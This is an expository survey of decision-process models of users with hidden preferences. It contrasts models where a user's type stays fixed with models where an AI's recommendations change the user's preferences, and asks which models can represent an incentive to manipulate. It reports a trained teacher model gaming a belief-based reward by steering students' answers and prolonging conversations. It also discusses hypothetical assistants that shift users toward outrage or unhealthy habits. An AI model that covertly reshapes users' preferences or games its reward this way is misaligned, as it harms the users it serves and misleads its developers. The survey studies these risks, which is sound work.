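# Fixed user types and changing user preferences in decision-process models: which models can represent an incentive to manipulate

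## Hidden preferences and the two ways to model them

An AI system that serves a user has to infer the user's preferences from behavior, such as clicks in a recommender system or replies to a chatbot. Researchers often describe this situation as a decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds, and include the user's preference as a hidden variable. In one family of models, the preference is drawn once at the start and stays constant until the interaction ends, so the agent can only learn what it is. In a second family, the preference can change during the interaction, and the agent's actions can contribute to the change. Only models in the second family can represent an incentive to change what the user prefers.

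For example, a news assistant shows a user one item at a time. Each item is either calm or outraged in tone, and each user prefers one kind. At the start, 20% of users prefer outrage and 80% prefer calm. The assistant can see clicks but not preferences. A user clicks an item of the preferred kind with probability 0.9 and an item of the other kind with probability 0.1, so one click is good evidence of the user's preference but not proof.

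### The parts of a decision process

If the assistant could read the user's preference directly, its situation would be a Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. Here the state is the user's current preference, calm or outrage, and the actions are to show a calm item or an outrage item. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that a user who holds preference $s$ and receives item $a$ holds preference $s'$ at the next step. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward. If the assistant earns one point per click, that reward is 0.9 when the item matches the preference and 0.1 when it does not.

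"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In the example, how a user came to prefer outrage doesn't affect what that user does next. If ten outrage items in a row affect people more than ten spread over a month, the designer has to include recent history in the state, for instance as a count of recent outrage items.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which rewards count. The agent's task is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected total

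$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is easy when the assistant can observe the preference. It shows each user the preferred kind, and the expected total is 9 clicks over a horizon of ten items. The length of the horizon matters because changing a preference can increase clicks only later, and an objective with a one-step horizon doesn't count later clicks.

The real assistant cannot observe the user's preference directly, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP as an MDP with a set of observations (here, click and no click) and an observation function $O$, which gives the probability of each observation for each action and state. In the news example, a click is both the reward and the assistant's only evidence about the user.

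Since a single observation settles little, the agent needs memory, and the belief supplies it. A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through whatever change the transition function allows. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how well it predicts the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. (In this version the observation depends on the state after the action. A model in which the click reflects the preference before the item had any effect is equally expressive, but putting it in this form takes more states.)

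For a new user whose preference stays constant, the assistant's belief in "outrage" starts at 0.2. It shows a calm item, which has a 0.74 chance of a click, compared with 0.26 for an outrage item. If the user clicks, the belief in outrage drops to about 0.03. If the user ignores the item, the belief rises to about 0.69, and the assistant does better to show outrage next. Adapting to the first response raises the chance of a click on the second item from 0.74 to 0.82. An outrage item would have been equally informative as the first item because the click probabilities are symmetric, so this assistant never has to give up clicks to learn about the user, as it would in most problems.

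Remembering only the likelier preference would not be enough. A user who has ignored one calm item and a user who has ignored two both look like outrage readers, but the probability that the user prefers outrage is 0.69 for the first and 0.95 for the second. If each now clicks on a calm item, the first probability falls back to 0.2, making calm the better choice again, while the second falls only to 0.69.

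### A fact to discover or a condition to alter

That calculation assumed that the user's preference is constant. Only $T$ encodes this assumption in the formula, by giving probability one to a user who prefers calm now still preferring it at the next step, whatever the assistant shows. The sum then equals the old belief, so only evidence can change the belief.

If exposure to outrage items can turn some calm readers into outrage readers, $T$ changes but the states, actions and click probabilities stay the same. When the assistant shows an outrage item and the user ignores it, the probability it assigns to the user being an outrage reader falls to about 0.03 if preferences are constant. It falls less if preferences can change, because a calm reader who ignored the item may still have become an outrage reader by seeing it. The assistant is now estimating a preference that its own actions can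 change, so policies can differ in the users they produce as well as in how well they serve them.

A user's preferences can change without the assistant influencing them. For example, tastes in news may shift during an election campaign regardless of what a recommender shows. Such exogenous drift makes the user harder to track, but the assistant cannot alter it. The assistant can alter preferences if $T$ depends on its action, and otherwise it can only track them.

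*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a current example of treating preferences as facts to discover. It trained a language model to adapt to simulated users with hidden preferences. The 128 training personas fall into 32 preference types, and a persona's type stays fixed through a conversation of up to eight rounds. One persona, a design student, wants someone to listen and does not want advice. If the assistant advises her anyway, she gives shorter answers and withdraws. Her mood and openness change with the assistant's behavior, but her preference stays the same. The training method depends on fixed preferences because it compares rewards within groups of users who share a preference, and those groups would lose their meaning if users moved between them mid-conversation. Wang and colleagues list static preferences among the work's limitations.

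Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue for the opposite choice, treating preferences as state variables that change as the user interacts with the AI system. They support this with a long line of research in psychology. For example, after people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

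Whether a fixed or a changing hidden variable is more plausible depends on what the variable stands for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call it the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define it this broadly because current methods for learning what people want do not separate these things, so a bad mood or a false belief ends up in the learned "preference". A reader's settled taste in news might well stay the same for an hour, but the whole cognitive state behind their clicks is much less likely to.

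### Inference, influence and manipulation

Inference changes the assistant's belief about the user ($b$ in the notation above), while influence changes the user ($s$). A model can easily represent these changes separately, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that gain information from actions that change the world, because in general every action does both. In their example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later. The overlap is greater with people. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so even a survey question can be an intervention. An assistant that may ask users about their preferences but may not push them to change is therefore not guaranteed to be harmless.

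Defining influence also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use how preferences would have evolved had the system done nothing, and count any difference from this under the system's policy as influence. Suppose a reader would have turned to outrage during the election anyway. By this standard, an assistant that only follows that change has not influenced the reader, while one that keeps the reader calm has. For a news assistant, it isn't obvious whether "doing nothing" means showing an empty screen, listing items in order of publication, or something else, and the answer affects what counts as influence.

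This notion of influence is deliberately broad. It covers teaching and therapy as well as propaganda, so influence alone does not amount to manipulation. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), sort the possible meanings of "manipulation" along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose a calm reader comes to prefer outrage after a month with the assistant, and would not have done so without it. The assistant has influenced the reader, but we don't yet know whether it had an incentive to do so, whether it intended the change, whether the influence was covert or whether it harmed the reader.

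There is an incentive if the objective rewards the change. It may not, since the assistant may have misread a few stray clicks and shown outrage items by mistake, losing clicks as it did so. There is intent if the system acts as if it were pursuing the change. A rough test is whether the policy would still choose those items if they had no effect on taste. If it would, the change looks like a side effect. Covertness depends on what the user knows, so an assistant that announces that it is trying to widen someone's reading, and offers an off switch, is hardly covert. As for harm, the reader may be worse off, or may simply have become interested in politics. The definition the four authors propose requires a system to act as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly, but does not require harm. They also stress that there is no consensus definition of manipulation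 and no reliable way to measure it.

Of these four, a decision process directly represents only incentives. Given a transition function and an objective, one can work out whether the best policies change the user's preferences. A model that permits influence need not reward it. In the news example, both kinds of reader click at a rate of 0.9 once the assistant knows which kind each one is, so it would then gain nothing by converting anyone. An assistant that has to guess might gain, because users who all prefer the same thing are easier to serve than a mixture. In a model with constant preferences, no policy can change the preference, so none can score better by doing so. This lack of an incentive follows from the assumption and is not evidence about real users.

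The other axes need more than the two-state news model contains. It has no variable for what the user is aware of, so it cannot represent covertness. Judging harm requires a standard, and the user's initial and final preferences provide two. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more in the long run than encouraging good habits, and it ends up supporting her unhealthy eating. Alice is truly satisfied at the end, though she might have found that outcome horrifying at the beginning.

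A second example in the same work suggests that the mathematics alone will sometimes fail to settle such cases. An AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently wants never to see them, but after the change he would always want to see them, and no policy is best by both standards. Most people feel that the original Bob's preferences should count. But Carroll and colleagues show that changing only the story, while keeping every state, probability and reward the same, can make the influence seem desirable. The same is true of the news assistant. If the model's "outrage" state is renamed "foreign reporting", a policy that shifts readers from one state to the other looks more like education. The incentive is identical under either description, so calling it an incentive to manipulate requires a further judgment about what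 the states mean and whose evaluation has authority.

### Constant preferences as the usual assumption

Most training on human feedback treats preferences as a fact to discover, often without saying so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the system on the comparisons without a second model. According to Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, both methods fix the signal when the data are collected, and the deployed system keeps optimizing against a "static snapshot of preferences". They find the same assumption in personalized assistants, which take a user's currently inferred preferences as the target.

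People's answers are less steady than this. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six comparisons twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, answers to a repeated comparison changed between about 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. This is a reason not to treat one round of answers as final, although some of the changes may be due to inattention. The result isn't evidence of influence by AI, because nobody was trying to persuade the participants. Tomašev and colleagues do cite evidence of such influence, from a randomized experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on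 policy issues.

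## Models in which the user's type never changes

A constant hidden variable is plausible when it describes a physical object. An agent swinging a bat may not know its length and weight, but these stay the same throughout the swing. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) presents a model for tasks of this kind. Later models of users with hidden types have the same structure, although it's less obvious that a person's preferences stay constant.

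### Hidden parameters

The hidden-parameter MDP (HiP-MDP) describes a family of related tasks. An agent that has already swung several bats shouldn't have to start afresh with a new one, because bats differ in only a few respects. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris define the family by a tuple

$$\{S, A, \Theta, T, R, \gamma, P_\Theta\}.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as in any MDP, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. $\Theta$ is the set of possible hidden parameters, and $P_\Theta$ gives the probability of each. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a,\theta_b)$ gives the probability of the next state and has an extra argument, $\theta_b$, which is the hidden parameter of the current task $b$. At the start of each task, $\theta_b$ takes a random value from $P_\Theta$ and keeps it until the next task begins. The agent knows when a new task begins.

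A HiP-MDP is a POMDP whose hidden state is $\theta_b$, with two added assumptions. The first is that each task is an ordinary MDP once $\theta_b$ is known, so nothing else is hidden. The second is that $\theta_b$ stays constant during the task, or as Doshi-Velez and Konidaris put it, "the hidden state has no dynamics". They assume this because it makes $\theta_b$ much easier to infer. If $\theta_b$ represents a user's preference, the second assumption also means that no policy can change that preference in the model.

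In the original definition, all tasks share one reward function because the agent's goal is always to swing the bat. The hidden parameter affects only how the world responds. The news assistant, for which an outrage item is worth 0.9 clicks with one reader and 0.1 with another, can still fit this definition if the observed state records whether the user clicked the last item. The reader's type then affects how likely the "clicked" state is, while the reward for reaching it is one point for every reader. This works because clicks are observable, but an assistant that is supposed to maximize satisfaction, which it can't observe, needs a reward function that depends on the type.

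Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested the model on simulated machines. In one test, the agent had to swing a two-link pendulum upright without knowing the masses of the links. It had data from eight combinations of masses and was then tested on sixteen. It came close to the best possible performance within five episodes, while an agent that started from one average model of all the earlier pendulums took about fifteen.

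Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to simulated patients with HIV. The original learning method required every training task to go through the same combinations of states and actions, which is sometimes feasible with robots but impossible with patients. Killian and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that takes the state, action and hidden parameters as input and also estimates its own uncertainty. Each patient had six observable blood markers and 22 hidden parameters, which set rates such as infection and cell death. The agent could give either of two classes of drug, both, or neither, and it found a good treatment policy after one episode with a new patient. The hidden parameters in this model describe a person's physiology rather than their preferences, and they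 are still constant within a task.

In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020), the hidden parameters determine rewards as well as transitions. The main test used a simulated four-legged robot that had one disabled leg and earned reward for walking in a particular direction. The agent had to infer which leg was disabled and which direction was rewarded. After training on 12 of the 28 combinations, it did well on combinations it had not seen and beat an established method that had far more training data. The rewarded direction is like the preference in the news example, since both are hidden facts about what counts as success.

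Perez and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they suddenly moved the goal between episodes. The agent's estimate of the goal moved with it, while its estimates of the other parameters did not change. So such an agent can adjust to a change after it has happened, if it keeps updating on new data. But it does not plan for such changes, because its model assigns them zero probability.

### A finite set of types

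Designers who model users often prefer a short list of types to a continuous parameter. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a model of this form, the latent MDP (LMDP), for episodes of $H$ steps. It consists of $M$ MDPs with the same states and actions. MDP $m$ has its own transition function $T_m$, reward distribution $R_m$ and initial state distribution $\nu_m$. At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn at random, with probability $w_m$ for MDP $m$. The agent isn't told which MDP was drawn, and interacts with it until the episode ends. Its task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the $H$ steps, averaged over the $M$ MDPs with weights $w_m$.

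If readers' preferences never change, the news assistant is an LMDP with $M=2$. One MDP describes calm readers and has weight 0.8, and the other describes outrage readers and has weight 0.2. The objective averages over the two types, so a policy can score well overall while serving one of them badly.

Researchers have introduced the same model several times under different names. Kwon and colleagues list hidden-model MDP, contextual MDP, concurrent MDP, multitask reinforcement learning and "multi-modal" MDP. The last is apparently a slip for multi-model MDP, the name used in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024). The contextual version was designed with users in mind from the beginning. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) describe a website that infers a customer's characteristics from the customer's behavior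 and adapts to them. They treat characteristics such as gender, age, location and device as a "hidden static parameter". These hardly ever change during a visit, but what the customer wants to buy might.

A model's name does not reliably indicate whether the user's type is fixed. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) defines a two-player "HiP-MDP" with an additional function that takes both players' actions as inputs and determines how the hidden parameter evolves during an episode. The term "contextual MDP" has a similar range of meanings. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes extensions in which the context evolves by itself from step to step. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes these from contexts that take one value per episode and from contexts whose evolution depends on states or actions.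 To find out whether a model leaves room for influence, one has to check the rule for how its hidden variable changes and whether the agent's action appears in that rule.

### How the belief moves

When the type is fixed, the agent's belief that it faces type $m$ changes from step to step according to

$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\,T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,T_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_k(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

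This is the general POMDP update without the sum over possible changes in the hidden state. The agent multiplies its old belief in each type by the probability that this type would have produced what just happened, and rescales. There is no step at which the type moves. ($T_m$ describes how the observed state moves for a user of type $m$.)

Suppose the assistant shows a new reader an outrage item. Its belief in "outrage" is 0.20. If the reader clicks, the new belief is

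$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx 0.69.$$

If the reader doesn't click, it is $0.02/0.74\approx 0.03$.

The order of the evidence makes no difference, because the update only multiplies and rescales. If a reader ignores five outrage items in a row and then clicks on the next five, each ignored item divides the odds of "outrage" by nine and each click multiplies them by nine. After ten items the belief is back at 0.20, just as it would be if the clicks had alternated with the ignored items. A human editor would probably suspect that this reader's taste had changed. The assistant can't represent that explanation, because every type in its model behaves the same way from start to finish.

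The two possible results of showing the outrage item also balance. The assistant expects a click with probability 0.26, so its expected belief after the item is $0.26\times 0.69+0.74\times 0.03$, which is 0.20 again (exactly, if one doesn't round). This holds for any action $a$ and any set of observations $o$:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,\frac{b(m)\Pr(o\mid m,a)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)} = b(m)\sum_o \Pr(o\mid m,a)=b(m).$$

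The assistant's belief that a reader prefers "outrage" is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Because this holds for every action, it holds for every policy. The assistant can choose items that will move its beliefs toward 0 for some readers and toward 1 for others, or items that will teach it little, but it can't choose items that it expects to raise its belief in "outrage" on average. Its beliefs average 0.20 because, in its model, 20% of readers prefer outrage at both the start and the end.

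The balance holds only when the probabilities come from the assistant's own model. For any particular reader, the belief moves on average toward that reader's actual preference. After one outrage item it averages about 0.63 for readers who prefer outrage and 0.09 for those who prefer calm, and these average to 0.20 only if the two kinds of reader occur in the proportions the assistant assumes. If 40% of the actual audience prefers outrage, the average belief after one outrage item is 0.31. A persistent drift in the average is therefore a sign that the model is wrong, but the cause could be a wrong starting proportion, wrong click rates or readers who change.

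### Earning clicks and learning about the user

In a fixed-type model an action can earn reward now, and it can supply information that helps the agent earn more later. Let $V_n(b)$ be the largest number of clicks the assistant can expect from the next $n$ items when its belief is $b$. Then

$$V_n(b)=\max_a\left[r(b,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\right],$$

where $r(b,a)$ is the chance of a click on the next item and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after showing item $a$ and observing $o$. The first term is what the item earns immediately. In the second term, the item matters only through the beliefs it leads to. A bat-swinging agent's actions also move the bat, which is part of the observed state, but they don't change its length.

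In the original news example these two purposes never conflict, because calm and outrage items are equally informative. They do conflict if the assistant can also show a weather report, which every reader clicks with probability 0.75. For a new reader this is slightly better than a calm item, which has a 0.74 chance of a click. But both types are equally likely to click the weather report, so showing it leaves the belief at 0.20. An assistant that only looks one item ahead will show the weather report forever and never learn the reader's type.

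If the assistant has two items to show, it gets more clicks on average by starting with a calm one. If the reader clicks, the assistant shows another calm item, which now has a 0.88 chance of a click. If not, it shows the weather report, because it isn't sure enough that the reader's type is "outrage" to show an outrage item instead. The second item then gets 0.845 clicks on average, compared with 0.75 for a second weather report. The assistant loses 0.01 clicks on the first item and gains 0.095 on the second, which is the value of the information. Over ten items, showing only the weather report gets 7.5 clicks on average. Showing whichever of calm and outrage currently looks better gets about 8.7, and an assistant that knew the reader's type from the start would get 9.

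The martingale property helps to explain why information is worth having. The expected value of any given plan is an average of its values for the different types, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. $V_n$ is the value of the best plan at each belief, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Information spreads out the belief but leaves its average unchanged, which can only raise the expected value of a convex function or leave it the same. The assistant therefore never expects, under its own model, to lose from free information.

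The equation cannot represent the other conceivable way to improve the second term, which is to change the reader's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

### A recommender whose users may leave

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) applies a fixed-type model to a recommender that has no data about individual users. Privacy rules may limit a company to group-level information, such as how common each type of user is and how much each type likes each category of content. In the paper's model, Rec-APC, a user of unknown type arrives and the system recommends one category at a time. If the user likes the item, the system earns one point, updates its belief about the user's type and continues. If the user dislikes it, they leave for good. The objective is to maximize the expected number of likes.

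Keinan and Ben-Porat's example has two equally common user types. The first likes category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. The second likes category 1 with probability 0.10 and category 2 with probability 0.81. A greedy system recommends category 2, since a random user likes it with probability 0.80 and category 1 with probability only 0.525. It learns almost nothing about the user's type, so it continues with category 2 and gets an average of 4.01 likes per user. The optimal policy always recommends category 1 and gets 9.55. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the ratio of optimal to greedy likes can be arbitrarily large in other instances.

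The higher average comes entirely from users of the first type, who give 19 likes each under the optimal policy instead of about 3.8. Users of the second type give 0.11 instead of 4.3, because most of them leave at once. After one like, the system's belief that a user is of the first type rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and most of the remaining users are of that type, although nobody's taste has changed. The martingale property still holds because the belief falls to 0.05 after a dislike. Those users have left, so a record of only the remaining users would show beliefs drifting upward.

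Keinan and Ben-Porat describe such choices as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, but this differs from the weather example. A dislike ends the session, so the system continues only after a like, and its whole policy is a list of recommendations that it could write down in advance. It can't respond differently to different users. Planning ahead lets it choose recommendations that suit the users it expects to stay longest.

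The optimal policy provably settles on one category eventually and recommends it forever if no two types like any category equally, each type has a single favorite, and no type is certain to like any category. This happens because the belief about the user's type eventually concentrates on one type, and further information is then worth too little to justify recommending anything but that type's favorite. In simulations with ten categories, the average uncertainty about the type fell roughly exponentially with the number of recommendations.

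Keinan and Ben-Porat wrote an algorithm to compute good policies. It builds up lists of recommendations and discards any list that could not beat the best one found so far, even if the system were told the user's type. They compared it with SARSOP, a general-purpose POMDP solver. Both find the same policy up to a chosen precision, so they compared only speed. On synthetic data, the new algorithm was faster unless there were many more categories than types. It was also faster at every size they tried on data from MovieLens, a collection of a million film ratings by 6,040 people. For that test, they grouped the people and films into clusters and turned average ratings into probabilities of a like. Averaging removes any change in a person's taste before the planning starts, so the result cannot show whether film viewers have fixed types.

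### A teacher rewarded for learning about the student

Language models can't list every possible reply and apply Bayes' rule to each, but developers can train them under the same assumption that the user's type is fixed. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a conversation as a POMDP whose hidden part is a user type, "assumed fixed throughout the conversation". The user's replies and rating both depend on this type. Wan, Wu and colleagues mention that users evolve over time as a reason to learn about them during the conversation instead of relying on an old profile, so the assumption covers only a single conversation.

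Ordinary training gives such a system little reason to ask about the user early on. The reward arrives only at the end, and a policy that suits the most common type already does fairly well. Wan and colleagues therefore add a reward at each turn for improvement in the system's belief about the user:

$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1})-\phi(b_t).$$

Here $\phi$ measures how good a belief is, for example by the probability it assigns to the user's true type, which the researchers know during training because they simulate the users. An earlier theorem shows that adding a reward of this form, the difference between successive values of a function of the belief, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The extra reward is meant only to make that policy easier to find. Wan and colleagues get the belief from a separate language model that reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each type.

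Wan and colleagues trained a teacher model on simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and judged the teacher with the added reward to be better adapted to the student in 75.25% of comparisons with a teacher trained without it. On general conversation quality, the new teacher won only 40.25%. A version that rewarded gains in the logarithm of the probability won 74% on adaptation and 57.5% on quality. Wan and colleagues also built a task in which an adviser recommends exercise to people with 20 attributes, five of them relevant. For this task, they report only that a scripted questioner succeeded 88% of the time, which shows that the task can be solved but not that the training method works on it.

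The teacher's behavior depended heavily on how the reward was defined. When the teacher was rewarded at every turn for the current accuracy of the belief, rather than for its improvement, it learned to prolong the conversation. Another version rewarded certainty about the type, whether or not the belief was correct. The teacher trained this way won 96% of comparisons with the ordinary teacher on adaptation when students were hands-on, but 0.5% when they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as the teacher trying to get the model that estimates the type to assign every student the same one.

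An agent that updates by Bayes' rule with the right probabilities could not expect to gain from steering the student's answers. If students of both types tend to agree with a teacher's enthusiastic suggestion, their agreement is poor evidence of what they prefer, and the update gives it little weight. A language model that estimates the type from a transcript may not make this correction, and then the teacher can push the estimate in a chosen direction. In one of the published conversations, a student first says that they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and proposes some experiments, and the student answers that they learn best by doing things. In the formal model, the student's type is the same before and after this exchange, so the second answer can only be misleading evidence about it.

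## Models in which the agent's actions change the user's preferences

A model can represent the teacher's remark changing what the student prefers, and not just what the student says, only if its transition function lets the student's preference depend on the teacher's action.

### Adding change to the belief update

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems* (2016) gave an early argument for treating recommendation as a POMDP. It argued that a recommender never sees a user's reactions to all of its items, so it should treat the reactions it does see as signs of a hidden state. This argument applies equally to a constant hidden state. To let preferences change, the designer makes the hidden state $s$ a preference state, which represents what the user wants now and can change from step to step.

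Suppose an outrage item turns a calm reader into an outrage reader with probability 0.5, and the change is permanent. Calm items change nobody. The reader first clicks or doesn't, according to the preference they arrived with, and only then may change. The assistant's belief update follows the same order. It starts by weighing the evidence, exactly as in a fixed-type model, which gives an intermediate belief $\tilde b$. Then it adds a prediction step, which carries the belief through the change that the item may have caused:

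$$b'(s')=\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\tilde b(s).$$

For a new reader the belief in "outrage" is 0.20. If the reader clicks on an outrage item, the evidence raises it to 0.69. Half of the remaining 0.31 then moves over as well, which gives 0.85. If the reader ignores the item, the evidence lowers the belief to 0.03, and the prediction step raises it to 0.51. So the assistant can watch someone ignore an outrage item and end up more confident that they prefer outrage. (This happens only when the item is quite persuasive. If it converted fewer than about 18% of calm readers, the belief would still fall after an ignored item, though by less than with constant preferences.)

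The reader clicks with probability 0.26, so the expected belief after one outrage item is $0.26\times 0.85+0.74\times 0.51$, or 0.60. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[b'(s')\mid b,a]=\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

Evidence still doesn't change the belief on average, so any expected change comes from the prediction step. The belief is no longer a martingale for every action. A calm item leaves its expected value at 0.20 and an outrage item raises it to 0.60, so the assistant's choice of item determines whether the belief is expected to rise. The rise reflects a real change in readers' preferences. Of 100 new readers, 20 prefer outrage at the start, about 60 do after everyone has seen one outrage item, and about 90 do after two more.

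The assistant can now represent the human editor's suspicion that a reader's taste has shifted, so the order of the evidence matters too. Suppose a reader sees two outrage items, ignores one and clicks on the other. With constant preferences, the belief returns to 0.20 in either order. With the new transition function, it ends at 0.95 if the reader ignored the first item and clicked on the second, because this order suggests that the reader's taste changed. In the opposite order it ends at 0.69, because ignoring the second item suggests a calm reader who had clicked on the first by chance, though the reader may still have changed after ignoring the second.

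When the assistant plans ahead, an item can still matter because it earns a click or supplies information, but it can now also matter because it changes the reader's preferences and therefore how the reader responds to later items.

### Change that the agent causes and change that it only follows

Detecting influence in a model requires comparing its predictions for different actions, because the expected belief can rise even when the assistant has no influence. For example, an election might turn half of all calm readers into outrage readers, whatever the assistant shows them. The expected belief would again rise from 0.20 to 0.60 after one outrage item, but it would rise just as much after a calm item.

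The election is an example of exogenous drift. *Ada-Diffuser* has a general model of such drift, in which a hidden context follows the rule $c_t\sim p(c_t\mid c_{t-1})$, which contains neither the agent's action nor the observed state. One of its test tasks is a simulated running robot in a wind whose speed rises and falls over time. The agent's actions control how the robot moves but don't affect the wind. The drift is exogenous only if the rule excludes the observed state as well as the action. If a reader's taste depended on which accounts they follow, an assistant that could suggest accounts could change that taste indirectly.

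An agent can track drift well even if it cannot influence it. *Ada-Diffuser* includes a proof that four consecutive steps of data, one of them later than the step of interest, are enough to recover the hidden context at that step, up to a relabeling of its values. The proof assumes, among other things, that different contexts lead to detectably different behavior. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), a hidden parameter also drifts by its own random process, for instance along a noisy sine wave. Since the parameter can return to earlier values, an agent benefits from remembering how it handled them.

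In other models the hidden variable is constant within an episode and changes only between episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) defines a dynamic-parameter MDP. Unlike in a HiP-MDP, each episode's parameter depends on the previous episode's through $p(z^{i+1}\mid z^i)$. One of the paper's motivating examples is a robot that assists a person whose preferences gradually change. The learning method infers the parameter of each past episode from what happened in it, predicts the next parameter, and gives the prediction to the policy. But $p$ does not depend on the robot's behavior, so in this model the robot can anticipate the person's next preference but not influence it.

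*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) similarly assumes that an exogenous process changes the MDP between episodes, and lists human-machine interaction among its intended applications. The agent's goal is to minimize regret, the gap between the best achievable score in each episode and the score it gets. As long as no policy affects which MDPs occur, the best achievable scores are constants, and minimizing regret is the same as maximizing reward. If the agent can change users, the two goals could differ, because the agent could lower its regret by making later users easy to serve perfectly, even if those users clicked less.

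The timing of a preference change is separate from its cause. For example, a news app might treat each evening's session as an episode. If tonight's items alter a reader's taste, the change carries over into tomorrow's episode. An assistant built on $p(z^{i+1}\mid z^i)$ could track and even predict this change, but it would attribute its own influence on the reader to drift.

A model's definition can also allow the agent to influence the user when its training does not. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses a "HiP-MDP" in which both players' actions affect how a hidden parameter evolves. The parameter stands for a partner's strategy in a cooperative cooking game. During training, the algorithm picks one strategy for the simulated partner at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The partner reacts to what happens in the kitchen, but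 the agent can't change the partner's strategy and so gets no experience of doing so. To follow partners who switch strategies mid-game, the trained agent keeps a running estimate of the partner's current strategy and adjusts when its predictions fail.

### Rules for how tastes move

An action-dependent transition function still leaves open which way preferences move. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule in which people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. A vector $p_t$ of length one represents the user's preference, and each item is also a vector $q$ of length one. The user's affinity for the item is the inner product $p_t^\top q$, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposite. After the recommender shows item $q_t$, the preference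 becomes

$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

rescaled to length one. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how impressionable the user is. The affinity works as both the user's rating of the item and the size and direction of the push.

If the recommender shows the same item again and again, the preference converges quickly to $q$ when the initial affinity is positive and to $-q$ when it is negative. If the user likes the item and the step size $\eta$ is constant, the tangent of the angle between the preference and the item shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ at every step. For example, with $\eta=0.5$ and an initial affinity of 0.17, the affinity is 0.80 after five showings and above 0.99 after ten.

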